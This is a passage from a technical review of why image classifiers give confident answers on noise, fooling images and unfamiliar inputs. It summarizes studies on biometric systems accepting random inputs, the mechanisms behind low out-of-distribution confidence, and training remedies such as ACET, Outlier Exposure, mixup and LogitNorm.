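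People did no better than chance at picking the network's label for the static evolved for MNIST, or for the ImageNet static that Dujmović and colleagues made with gradient steps. But a few CPPN images are easy to recognize, such as the one labeled "chainlink fence", which looks like a chain-link fence. "Unrecognizable" therefore fits most of the static but is too strong for some of the patterned images.

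Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it is a dog. A softmax classifier has to pick a label from its list in either case. This distinction explains how a network can choose a sensible label for a strange image, but not why it gives that label 99% confidence. People's answers for most of the images were spread over many labels, and Zhou and Firestone concede that people probably didn't recognize most of the images spontaneously.

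Making people choose a label also hides how often they would rather not answer. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, added a "cannot tell" option. He altered CIFAR-10 photographs until many looked like colored noise, while keeping the network's original, correct label. The network's confidence stayed near 100%. Five people recognized 85% of the unaltered photographs but only 8% of the most altered ones, and they chose "cannot tell" for 83% of those. This was a small pilot, with only 12 answers for the most altered photographs. The altered images may also retain traces of the original object, since a second network still labeled 48.5% of them correctly.

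### Random inputs to biometric systems

Nguyen and colleagues worried that fooling images could be a security problem. A face or voice recognition system might accept noise in place of a real person, and bystanders might not notice anything wrong.

Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020), in *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*, studied a simpler version of this problem that needs no search. They built systems that recognize people by face, voice, gait or touchscreen swipes. Each system turns a sample into a list of features scaled between 0 and 1, and a separate classifier for each user accepts or rejects the list. Designers usually judge security by the false positive rate, here the share of other people's samples that the classifier accepts. But an attacker who can bypass the camera or microphone can also send inputs that didn't come from a person.

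Zhao and colleagues sent a million random feature lists to each classifier. The results for faces, averaged over users, varied greatly between methods:

| Method | False positive rate | Random inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Radial support vector machine | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| Deep neural network | 0.095 | 0.10 |

A support vector machine looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes, and a random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. Random inputs were accepted more often than other people's samples in nine of the 16 combinations of method and biometric. The deep networks accepted both kinds of input at similar rates on average, but for some users they accepted random inputs much more often.

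The worst result came from a random forest, which has neither ReLUs nor softmax, so the explanation must be more general. It resembles the one that Nguyen and colleagues gave for fooling images. Suppose the first feature is below 0.5 in all of a user's samples and above 0.5 in everyone else's. A boundary at 0.5 separates the user from other people perfectly, but it also accepts half of all random inputs, no matter how many other features there are.

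The user's samples occupy almost none of that accepted half. If they cover at most half the range of each of n features, they fill at most 1/2ⁿ of the space. Zhao and colleagues estimated that an average user's samples fill about 6 × 10⁻⁹⁸ of the space defined by the 512 face features. Training doesn't penalize a classifier for accepting the empty space around these samples, because no training example lies there.

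The share of this space that a classifier accepts depends partly on how varied the samples are. In simulations with 50 users, making one user's samples more varied raised the share of random inputs accepted for that user to nearly 1, while the error rates on people rose only slightly. Making the other users' samples more varied lowered that share, because the classifier had to reject more of the space.

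This suggests adding artificial samples to the "reject" class as a defense. Zhao and colleagues drew these from a beta distribution, a family of distributions on values from 0 to 1, and adjusted it to each user's average features. For the face system's random forest, the acceptance rate for random inputs fell from 0.78 to 0.00, while the false positive rate stayed at 0.03. The acceptance rate for random inputs was then below the false positive rate in 14 of the 16 combinations. The exceptions were the linear support vector machines for faces and voices.

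The artificial samples added as a defense did not protect against random images. When Zhao and colleagues passed images of random pixels through the network that extracts face features, the linear support vector machine accepted 12% of them before the defense and 14% after it. The features of these images fill an even smaller part of the space than a user's own samples do, so the artificial samples almost never land there. Adding features from random images to the "reject" class lowered acceptance to 3% or less for every method, for both faces and swipes.

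A classifier that compares a new sample with the user's average sample may avoid the problem from the start. In a simulation, one such classifier accepted almost no random inputs, but it made more mistakes on samples from people than the other methods did.

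## Why do many unfamiliar inputs get low confidence instead?

A classifier is usually less confident about unfamiliar pictures than about familiar ones, unless someone has searched for a picture that fools it. When pictures are ranked by softmax confidence to separate familiar from OOD ones, published AUROCs mostly fall between 0.75 and 0.99, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Methods designed to measure uncertainty typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. These results contradict the view, held by many researchers, that softmax confidence cannot reveal a lack of knowledge. Pearce and colleagues quote a dozen papers and talks that express this view.

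Pearce and colleagues attribute the low confidence on many unfamiliar inputs to the arrangement of the class weights in the last layer and to the information that earlier layers filter out.

### Evenly spaced class weights

Trained networks space their class weight vectors roughly evenly. Pearce and colleagues prove that even spacing minimises cross-entropy plus a penalty on large weights, if the classes are equally common and their average feature vectors have a fixed length.

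Softmax gives low confidence near the boundaries between classes. Training pushes each class's features along that class's weight vector, away from every boundary, and even spacing keeps the low-confidence region between the classes large. An input that resembles none of the classes is therefore more likely to fall in that region.

To test this, the researchers fixed the last layer's weights in different layouts and trained the rest of a small network on three digit classes, with pictures of clothing as OOD inputs. Accuracy was between 99.2% and 99.6% in all cases. The AUROC was 0.989 with evenly spaced weights and 0.986 when those weights were trained normally, but only 0.70 to 0.74 with three uneven layouts. So networks that classify digits about equally well can differ greatly in how well they distinguish clothing from digits. The test covers only three classes and one set of OOD pictures.

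### Missing features

Good spacing helps only if unfamiliar inputs produce different features from familiar ones. Pearce and colleagues argue that they usually do, because a deep network acts as a filter. A convolutional layer responds most strongly to patches that match its weights, and training adjusts those weights to detect whatever separates the classes. An unfamiliar picture seldom contains these features, so its activations tend to be small. If it contains some, they rarely occur in a familiar combination.

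Small activations reduce the feature norm, and odd combinations reduce the cosine between the features and the nearest weight vector. Both narrow the logit gap. Take ten evenly spaced weight vectors of length 1, with no biases. The ten cosines then add up to zero, and if the nine losing classes tie, the gap is 10/9 of the feature norm times the largest cosine. The table shows the resulting confidence:

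| Feature norm | Cosine of 1 | Cosine of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9996 | 0.94 |
| 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| 2.25 | 0.58 | 0.28 |

Halving the cosine has the same effect as halving the norm. In ResNet-18 classifiers trained on five datasets, both tended to be lower for out-of-distribution images than for familiar ones.

The researchers also tested the filter on random images. They shrank MNIST digits to 9 by 9 pixels, made every pixel black or white, and trained a small convolutional network on the result. They then drew 2²⁷ (about 134 million) of the 2⁸¹ (about 2.4 × 10²⁴) possible images at random and kept the five that the network most confidently assigned to each digit. All of these looked noisy but contained features reminiscent of the digits.

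This is good evidence that digit-like features raise confidence even in static. But we can infer little from it about typical static, because picking 50 images out of 134 million is itself a search for high confidence, and the result doesn't include the average confidence of the rest.

Depth seems to strengthen the filter. When Pearce and colleagues added convolutional layers to networks trained on digits or clothing, accuracy soon leveled off, but the AUROC for telling the two datasets apart kept improving.

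The filter does not prevent high confidence on scaled inputs, because magnifying an image also magnifies the features the filter lets through. Pearce and colleagues therefore consider the usual two-dimensional illustrations of overconfidence misleading. With only two input values there is almost nothing to filter, and scaling is the most obvious way to get far from the data. They also question whether a digit with magnified pixel values should count as OOD.

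### Where the remaining errors come from

Confidence still fails to separate many pictures, and Pearce and colleagues tried to divide the blame. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of five datasets and used the other four as OOD inputs. They then compared three scores:

1. The entropy of the softmax output, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes.
2. The same entropy after dividing all logits by 10, which undoes any saturation.
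3. The density of the final features under a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the training features. This score is low wherever training features are rare, even if softmax is confident there.

They attributed the improvement from the first score to the second to saturation. They attributed the improvement from the second to the third to extrapolation, meaning that an OOD input lands in a region where softmax is confident but the training data is absent. The errors left after the third score they put down to feature overlap, because no score based on the final features can separate inputs that share them. The table gives the loss from each cause, in percentage points of AUROC:

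| Training data | Saturation | Extrapolation | Feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.0 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 0.0 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Average | 0.0 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

A caption in the paper calls saturation the dominant cause, but these figures contradict that. The average also obscures differences between the networks. Overlap caused most of the harm in those trained on color photographs, but extrapolation caused several times more harm than overlap in the two trained on digits and clothing.

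In one example of overlap, a network trained on three classes, including ankle boots, consistently labeled handwritten digits as boots with high confidence because its final features were the same for both.

This division of the errors is rough. If the Gaussian mixture describes the training features badly, the errors this causes count as overlap. The extrapolation column also includes errors caused by ambiguous training pictures, which should get low confidence and are therefore hard to tell from OOD pictures. A zero for saturation means only that saturation didn't change the ranking, since confidences of 0.999 and 0.9999 still rank in the right order. None of the OOD inputs was noise.

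Pretraining on ImageNet nearly eliminated the problem. EfficientNet classifiers pretrained this way and then adapted to five other datasets reached an average AUROC of 99.5% with softmax entropy and 100.0% with feature density. Part of the gain may come from an easier test, because the five datasets (satellite images, tissue samples, pets, flowers and bean leaves) look very different from each other.

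### Predictions that drift toward the average label

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues examine how predictions drift toward a constant as inputs become less familiar. They find that this constant tends to be close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the best answer the network could give without seeing the input.

For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the best prediction that ignores the input gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels. With ten equally common digits, each gets 0.1, which researchers consider the ideal output for static. But if 90% of a medical dataset is healthy, "healthy" gets 0.9, and a network whose output moves toward this prediction on unfamiliar inputs will look confident about them.

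Kang and colleagues tested the idea on eight datasets:

- CIFAR-10, with corrupted versions of its photographs as the unfamiliar inputs
- ImageNet, with sketches and artistic renditions
- household objects, with a change from product photographs to other styles such as clip art
- two datasets of living and non-living things, with new subtypes of the same classes
- skin lesions, with patients from other countries
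- faces, with added blur
- Amazon reviews, with new reviewers

They measured unfamiliarity by training a simple classifier to distinguish the new inputs from the training data. The score was the average probability the classifier gave to the correct source, so 0.5 means that it could not tell them apart and 1 means that it always could. They measured the distance between a prediction and the constant with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. With ten equally common classes, the divergence is 0 for an even spread and 2.30 for complete certainty. It is 0.51 when one class gets a probability of 0.5 and the other nine share the rest equally.

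As the unfamiliarity score rose, the distance fell. The trend held for convolutional networks and a language model, and across three loss functions. One of these losses trains a network to predict a number and a margin of error for that number. The margin grew for unfamiliar inputs, so a shrinking of all outputs can't explain the drift.

However, most of these inputs still belonged to the task, such as sketches of dogs for a classifier that recognizes dogs, or blurred faces for a model that predicts age. The results therefore apply more to degraded or restyled pictures than to static. The test on Amazon reviews was also biased because the researchers kept only the new reviews that the classifier got wrong, and classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong.

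### How the signal fades

To find the cause, Kang and colleagues tested a four-layer digit network on rotated digits and a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 on photographs with added noise. At each layer, they multiplied the activations by the next layer's weights, squared the length of the result, and compared the average with that for ordinary images. In the later layers, this average fell as the rotation or noise increased, and the drop grew from layer to layer.

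Many unfamiliar inputs get low confidence, apparently because trained weights respond strongly to only a few directions. For example, a layer might pass on the first of two numbers and discard the second. The inputs (5, 0) and (3, 4) both have length 5, but the layer would output 5 for the first and 3 for the second. Training aligns the activations of familiar images with the directions that the next layer passes on. The researchers found that when images were rotated or noisy, a smaller share of the activations pointed in those directions.

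Biases don't depend on the input, so they matter more as the signal from the input fades. To see what the biases produce alone, Kang and colleagues set the signal at a late layer to zero and ran the remaining layers. The output closely matched the optimal constant solution.

They saw the same trends in an ImageNet ResNet-50, and in smaller networks with batch normalization, layer normalization or neither.

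### What the theorem assumes

Kang and colleagues also prove a version of this for a simplified two-class ReLU network with no biases and inputs of length at most 1. They assume that training uses an exponential loss and infinitely small steps, and that the network reaches the solution with the smallest weights. They also assume that a smaller network with weights of limited size can separate the training examples by a margin of 1.

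Under these conditions, each weight matrix in a deep, wide network comes close to passing on a single direction. Suppose that, at some layer, the OOD activations have an average component of at most ε along that direction. The average size of the network's output is then at most about

C₀(ε + C₂^(−1/L) √((L + 1)/L))

where L is the number of layers and C₀ and C₂ are constants.

Kang and colleagues suggest that OOD inputs will usually miss the favored direction because training never adjusted the network to them, but the theorem doesn't prove this. The bound is also weaker than described. As L grows, the second term in the brackets approaches 1 instead of 0. Since C₀ is at least 1 under the stated assumptions, the bound for very deep networks is no lower than the margin of 1 that the training examples must reach. An earlier line of the proof contains a tighter expression that does approach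 0, so the argument can probably be repaired.

There is no conflict with the scaling theorem, because the length limit excludes inputs scaled up indefinitely.

### Two exceptions

The appendix reports two cases in which the tendency reversed. In the first, the researchers altered digits with a gradient step to fool the classifier. The altered digits produced larger activations than ordinary digits throughout the network, and predictions further from the constant. Kang and colleagues suggest that the gradient step aligns the input with the network's weights, which is the opposite of what happens to a randomly chosen unfamiliar input.

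The second case involves inputs closer to static. When researchers blurred the pictures given to a network trained to estimate age from faces, its activations shrank, as expected. Impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, made the activations grow and moved the predictions away from the constant. The network also predicted higher ages as the noise increased. The researchers suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, noise can contain the features a network has learned to detect, and the layers then pass the signal on instead of shrinking it.

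### Using the drift to abstain

A designer can choose the loss so that the constant is a cautious answer. Kang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 to predict the reward for each choice: 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Guessing a class blindly earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so abstaining is the better blind choice. As the researchers added noise, the predicted rewards approached −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining, and the networks abstained more often.

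### Abnormally large activations

*ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) reports an apparently opposite result for the last hidden layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50. The units' average activations were nearly equal over ImageNet photographs but varied greatly over photographs of unfamiliar plants, with sharp peaks at some units. Scenes, textures and Gaussian noise gave similar peaks.

Their explanation is batch normalization, which uses means and standard deviations from the training images. Suppose a unit's raw value has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in training. If an unfamiliar image produces a raw value of 5, normalization turns it into (5 − 2)/0.5 = 6, an extreme value for that unit.

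Sun and colleagues tested this by recalculating the means and standard deviations used in batch normalization from a batch of OOD pictures. The peaks disappeared, and the AUROC for the plants rose from 0.90 to 0.996, using the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits as the score. But familiar and OOD pictures then went through different normalizations, which could help to separate them whatever caused the peaks. They also found similar patterns in networks with two other kinds of normalization, so batch normalization can't be the only cause.

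The peaks come partly from averaging. In a network with four classes and four units, where each class activates its own unit at 4 and leaves the others at 0, every familiar image has a feature norm of 4, but each unit's average over equally common classes is only 1. If every noise image gives activations of 2.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, its feature norm is only about 2.5, but the first unit's average is also 2.5. A set of similar inputs can therefore show peaks even if its features are small. The plant photographs were much less varied than ImageNet, and noise images often have nearly identical final features. Plotting the averages for a narrow slice of ImageNet, such as dogs, would show how much of the pattern comes from lack of variety.

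Averaging can't explain everything. Some individual OOD pictures must have had large activations that inflated their logits, because limiting large activations improved detection. Sun and colleagues capped every activation at 1.00, the level that 90% of activations on familiar images stay below. Across the plants, scenes and textures, the FPR at 95% TPR fell from 67% to 58% for softmax confidence, and from 58% to 31% for the log-sum-exp score. Accuracy on ImageNet dropped only from 75.1% to 73.8%.

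### Can both accounts be right?

An OOD input can have smaller features overall and still have a few unusually large activations. Later measurements support this, though not in every network. *DAVIS* (2026) compared the mean, standard deviation and maximum of the activations in each feature dimension. All three were higher for familiar inputs than for OOD ones in most dimensions, which fits the account of fading signals. A minority of units could still have large peaks on OOD inputs.

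*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) plotted the distribution of final features in several ImageNet networks. In a ResNet-50, the features of familiar images looked like the positive half of a normal distribution. Those of OOD images looked like the positive half of a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails, meaning many small activations and a few large ones. If the two distributions have the same standard deviation, about 30% of Laplace values lie within a quarter of a standard deviation of zero, compared with about 20% of normal values. Laplace values are also about 55 times as likely to be more than four standard deviations from zero. However, the match is only by eye, and in a vision transformer both sets of features looked normal.

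*Mahalanobis++* disputes that OOD inputs generally have smaller feature norms. It attributes the earlier evidence mainly to simple networks and very long training. In SwinV2-B, a large transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the feature norm varied strongly between familiar classes and even within them. A norm that is small for one class may be ordinary for another, so a small norm alone is a poor sign that an input is unfamiliar.

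*Mahalanobis++* notes that black or single-color images often produce small activations because they contain little variation. Small activations tend to lower softmax confidence. In SwinV2-B, though, they made the Mahalanobis score more likely to classify an image as familiar, because small activations lay closer to the class averages.

Smaller features also don't guarantee low confidence, because softmax saturates. In the CIFAR-10 network with a median gap of 14.4 between the top two logits, if the nine losing classes tie, a typical gap would have to shrink to 2.2, about 15% of its original size, before confidence fell to 0.5. A much smaller drop is enough to improve the AUROC, which depends only on ranking. The features of OOD inputs can therefore shrink as Pearce et al. and Kang et al. describe while the classifier remains badly overconfident.

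### What to expect from each kind of input

The table combines these results with the confidence measurements on noise and fooling images. The feature norms are relative to those of familiar pictures.

| Input | Expected feature norm | Expected confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled input | Grows with the scaling factor, unless the network normalizes each input separately | Approaches 1 in the limit |
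| Random noise with valid pixel values | Uncertain: added noise lowered it in one network and raised it in another | Low or high, depending on the network |
| Smoothed noise | Unknown, possibly smaller | Often high: averages of 0.46 to 0.83 in the ten-class networks of Hein and colleagues |
| Photographs of other things | Often smaller, sometimes with a few large activations | Usually below that of familiar pictures, but high where features overlap |
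| Optimised noise | Probably larger | Near 1 if the search succeeds |

The evidence conflicts most on random noise. Adding noise to CIFAR-10 photographs shrank the activations, while impulse noise on faces enlarged them, and Gaussian noise produced activation peaks in Sun and colleagues' ResNet-50. These tests used different networks and types of noise and measured different quantities, and two of them used noisy pictures instead of pure static, so they don't show which result is typical.

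It is also unclear how batch normalization affects activations on unfamiliar inputs. Sun and colleagues attribute abnormally large activations to it, but Kang and colleagues found that activations shrank with or without it. Kang and colleagues tested rotated digits and noisy photographs of familiar classes, whereas Sun and colleagues tested photographs of new subjects, so batch normalization may enlarge activations more when the subject of the picture changes.

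The closest evidence for smoothed noise is that activations shrink on blurred faces, but the comparison is weak because blurring removes detail from a face, while it gives static the broad patches of light and dark that photographs also have. Smoothed noise could also have a smaller feature norm and still get high confidence. If the losing classes have equal logits, the average confidences that Hein and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 correspond to gaps between the winning logit and the others of about 5.1 for test photographs and 3.7 for smoothed noise. A 27% smaller feature norm would explain that difference without any change of direction.

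The entry for optimised noise is also inferred by analogy, here with the digits altered by a gradient step. A search can raise confidence by enlarging the features or by turning them toward one class's weight vector. Either way, it finds the rare inputs that get through the filter, so the low confidence of typical unfamiliar pictures offers little protection against such a search.

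## Does training on noise remove the overconfidence?

Ordinary training never rewards low confidence, so one remedy is to add noise images to the training set and penalize confident answers on them. This almost completely removes the overconfidence on new noise of the same kind. It usually fails on noise optimized to produce confident answers, unless training includes a similar search for such noise. It also does little to reduce overconfidence on unfamiliar photographs that resemble the training photographs.

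### CEDA and ACET

Hein and colleagues tested two versions. The simpler one, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), minimizes

average of −log p_y(x) + λ × average of log max_k p_k(z)

The first average is the usual cross-entropy over training images x with labels y. The second averages the logarithm of the network's confidence on noise images z. With ten classes, this logarithm is 0 at full certainty and −2.30 when every class gets probability 0.1, so spreading the probability evenly lowers the loss. Hein and colleagues set λ to 1, which makes half of every batch noise, and used the same blurred noise as in their tests.

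The second version, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), penalizes the most confident answer near each noise image. It replaces the second average with

average of max over u of log max_k p_k(u)

where every pixel of u lies within 0.3 of the corresponding pixel of z. Computing this maximum exactly is impractical for a large network, so ACET approximates it with 40 gradient steps. Each step moves a pixel by 0.0075, so a pixel that always moves the same way just reaches the limit. The search makes ACET much slower than CEDA, which uses each noise image as it is.

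The test for optimised noise used 200 steps instead of 40 and ran separately against each finished network. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10:

| Measure | Ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMC on test photographs | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| MMC on random noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| MMC on optimised noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| AUROC for optimised noise | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 |
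| Test error | 8.87% | 8.87% | 8.44% |

CEDA made the classifier spread its probability evenly across the classes on random noise, without changing the architecture, the softmax or the test error. So neither ReLU layers nor softmax forces a classifier to be confident on such noise. But the classifier's confidence was low only around typical noise images. Within 0.3 per pixel of them, the search nearly always found an image with very high confidence, and CEDA was no better than ordinary training at separating those images from photographs.

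ACET removed nearly all of this remaining overconfidence. The slightly lower test error is probably not meaningful, since it amounts to 43 fewer mistakes on 10,000 photographs. On CIFAR-100, the MMC on optimised noise was 0.985 with CEDA and 0.013 with ACET, close to the 0.01 that results from spreading probability evenly across the 100 classes.

On MNIST, the exception, CEDA alone lowered the MMC on optimised noise from 1.000 to 0.102, while ACET lowered it only to 0.162. At the threshold that accepted 95% of the digits, about 4% of the optimised noise still passed under ACET, compared with 0.2% under CEDA. Both methods also made more mistakes on ordinary digits, with CEDA mislabeling 74 out of 10,000 and ACET 66, compared with 51 for the ordinary network.

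The ACET test used only the same kind of search as the training, starting from the same kind of noise and changing each pixel by at most 0.3. A longer search, such as the evolutionary one for fooling images, might still find an image that the network classifies with high confidence. A failed search also doesn't prove that no such image exists, which is why later methods aim for certified guarantees.

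ACET also lowered confidence on real images altered to cause mistakes, although its training included no such images. On altered CIFAR-10 photographs, the MMC fell from 1.000 to 0.633, which is still high. The AUROC for separating altered from unaltered photographs was 0.512, barely better than guessing.

### Unfamiliar photographs and scaled inputs

Both methods carried over to some unfamiliar pictures but not to others. The table gives the MMC:

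| Training data | Unfamiliar pictures | Ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clothing | 0.654 | 0.373 | 0.239 |
| MNIST | Letters | 0.821 | 0.787 | 0.752 |
| SVHN | Classrooms (LSUN) | 0.722 | 0.364 | 0.148 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms (LSUN) | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |

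Hein and colleagues note that confidence is harder to reduce when unfamiliar images are structured like the familiar ones. Letters consist of pen strokes, as digits do, and CIFAR-100 photographs have the same kinds of edges and textures as CIFAR-10 photographs. A network can keep the noise penalty low by learning to recognize noise, without learning where its ten classes end. House numbers may be easier because close-up photographs of them, like blurred noise, consist largely of smooth patches.

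ACET could not remove the problem of scaled inputs, because the network is still a ReLU network and Theorem 3.1 still applies. It did change how far random images had to be scaled to reach 99.9% confidence:

| Training data | Median factor, ordinary | Median factor, ACET | Clipped images above 95% confidence, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 50.2% |
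| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 0.0% |

The MNIST factor is finite but too large to matter in practice. With the other nine classes tied, 99.9% confidence requires a logit gap of about 9.1, so the gap grew on average by only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per unit of scaling. In the CIFAR-100 network, the median factor didn't change, yet the share of clipped images with high confidence fell from 99.8% to zero. ACET had lowered the network's confidence on the clipped images, which are valid inputs, but had barely changed its behavior on images scaled beyond the valid pixel range.

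### Training on unrelated photographs

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used real images instead of noise. For their CIFAR classifiers, these came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a varied collection from the web, after they had removed the pictures that also appear in CIFAR. They took a finished classifier and trained it for ten more epochs, adding a penalty on each outlier image:

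−(1/K) × the sum of log p_k over all K classes

This is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's output. Like CEDA's penalty, it is smallest when every class gets 1/K, but it corrects very confident answers more strongly. As the top logit rises, CEDA's penalty rises at a rate of 1 − p, where p is the confidence, while the outlier penalty rises at a rate of p − 1/K. With ten classes and a confidence of 0.9996, the rates are 0.0004 and 0.8996, so CEDA's penalty barely corrects the answer. This matters less for CEDA, which penalizes noise from the start of training, than it would if the penalty were applied to a finished classifier.

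The table gives the AUROC of softmax confidence before and after this extra training, called Outlier Exposure:

| Training data | Test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.947 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Coin-flip noise | 0.799 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.879 | 0.933 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes (LSUN) | 0.891 | 0.976 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 0.647 | 0.957 |
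| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.754 | 0.757 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Gaussian noise | 0.337 | 0.765 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Coin-flip noise | 0.620 | 0.651 |

Training on photographs thus improved detection of both noise and other photographs, while Hein and colleagues' training on noise hardly affected results on photographs similar to the training data. The two studies used different networks and noise, so the sizes of the effects aren't directly comparable. Hendrycks and colleagues had also used uniform noise, among other images, to help choose the weight of the penalty, so noise wasn't entirely new to their method. They didn't test optimised noise.

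The CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved on CIFAR-10 photographs, and the classifier for Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, still confused much of the noise with real pictures. For the Tiny ImageNet classifier, using a score based on all 200 probabilities instead of the confidence alone raised the AUROC for Gaussian noise from 0.765 to 0.971.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried synthetic outliers. When they used images distorted with noise, the classifier quickly memorized the statistical pattern of the noise and became no better at detecting other unfamiliar images. Nguyen and colleagues' retraining with a fooling class may have had a similar weakness. Images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model trained to produce realistic pictures, helped only slightly, raising the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.881 to 0.896. Adding Outlier Exposure raised it to 0.972.

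Variety in the outliers mattered more than their number. With outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes, a CIFAR-10 classifier scored 78.5% on the area under the precision-recall curve, another ranking measure. Thirty classes raised the score to 85.1%, but fifty raised it only to 85.3%. About 50,000 of the web images worked almost as well as the full collection.

Giving more weight to the outliers that were hardest for the classifier improved detection of the hardest unfamiliar images but made detection of noise slightly worse. This suggests that detecting noise and detecting these images require partly different features, so success at one is a poor guide to success at the other.

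### Mixing images and labels

Some changes to training reduce overconfidence without any outliers. Mixup blends random pairs of training images and blends their labels in the same proportion:

x = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j
y = λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1, not the penalty weight above. If λ is 0.7, a cat image blended with a truck image gets the label 0.7 cat and 0.3 truck. The loss for this image is lowest when the cat logit exceeds the truck logit by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A larger gap increases the loss, whereas with an ordinary label, widening the gap in favor of the correct class always reduces it.

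Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, tested this on noise. They trained VGG-16, a convolutional ReLU network, on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Their Gaussian noise had the same mean and variance as the training images, so its strength can't explain the results. They also tested temperature scaling and a form of dropout that averages ten predictions, each with a random part of the network switched off. The table gives the AUROC:

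| Method | Gaussian noise | Unfamiliar ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.733 | 0.806 |
| Mixup | 0.959 | 0.833 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.542 | 0.562 |
| Dropout | 0.706 | 0.789 |

Mixup helped far more with noise than with photographs. Temperature scaling made detection of unfamiliar images nearly as bad as guessing. Thulasidasan and colleagues attribute this to lower confidence on both familiar and unfamiliar images, but that can't be the whole explanation, because lowering every confidence can leave the ranking of the images by confidence unchanged.

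With ten classes, however, applying the same temperature to every image can change how the images rank by confidence. Suppose one image has logits of 10 and 7 for two classes and 0 for the other eight, while a second has 5.5 for one class and 0 for the other nine. Their confidences are 0.952 and 0.964. Dividing the logits by 5 reverses the order, with confidences of 0.38 and 0.25. Temperature scaling chooses T using only familiar images, so it does not guarantee that they will keep their ranking relative to noise.

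To find out why mixup works, Thulasidasan and colleagues blended the images but gave each blend only the label of the nearer class. The improvement in calibration disappeared, so the softer labels mattered and extra variety in the images was not enough. This is good evidence that all-or-nothing labels contribute to overconfidence on familiar images, but weaker evidence about noise, on which the comparison did not measure calibration.

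Softening the labels too much can make calibration worse. On CIFAR-10, the calibration error was 0.023 with ordinary training and 0.019 with mild mixup, but stronger mixup made the network underconfident and raised the error to 0.10.

In another test, they moved STL-10 images in random directions, further and further from the training data. The ordinary network first lost confidence and then quickly regained it, as expected from the argument about straight paths to infinity. The mixup network lost confidence more gradually, though the same argument applies to it.

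### Fixing the length of the logit vector

Wei and colleagues targeted the growth of the logits during training. Their method, LogitNorm, divides the list of logits f by its own length before computing the cross-entropy. The probability of class k in the loss is then proportional to

e^(f_k / (τ‖f‖))

where τ is a constant. Lengthening f doesn't change the loss, so the network can reduce it only by turning f towards the correct class. They set τ to 0.04 for CIFAR-10. A much larger value would make training difficult, because with ten classes and τ = 1 the loss can't fall below about 0.80 even if every prediction is right.

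At test time, they applied softmax to the original, undivided logits. The table compares this with ordinary training and with a direct penalty on the length of the logit vector. The AUROC and FPR are averages over six sets of unfamiliar pictures, and the unfamiliar pictures in the length column are house numbers:

| Training loss | Logit length, familiar / unfamiliar | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
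| Cross-entropy | 12.80 / 10.91 | 0.916 | 49.5% |
| Cross-entropy with a length penalty | 1.90 / 1.74 | 0.733 | 57.6% |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 / 0.49 | 0.969 | 15.7% |

Penalizing the length of the logit vector made the logits of familiar images almost as short as LogitNorm did, but detection got worse because the logits of unfamiliar images shrank too. With LogitNorm, familiar images had logit vectors three times as long as unfamiliar ones. So large logits alone don't explain why confidence fails to separate familiar from unfamiliar images. The formula for the LogitNorm loss doesn't explain the threefold difference either, since it ignores the length of the logit vector.

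LogitNorm also makes the network much less confident about familiar pictures. On CIFAR-10, the network labeled 94.7% of the photographs correctly, but its calibration error was 67 percentage points. If its confidence was below its accuracy throughout, its average confidence was about 0.28. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.4 points, compared with 0.7 points for ordinary training with the same correction.

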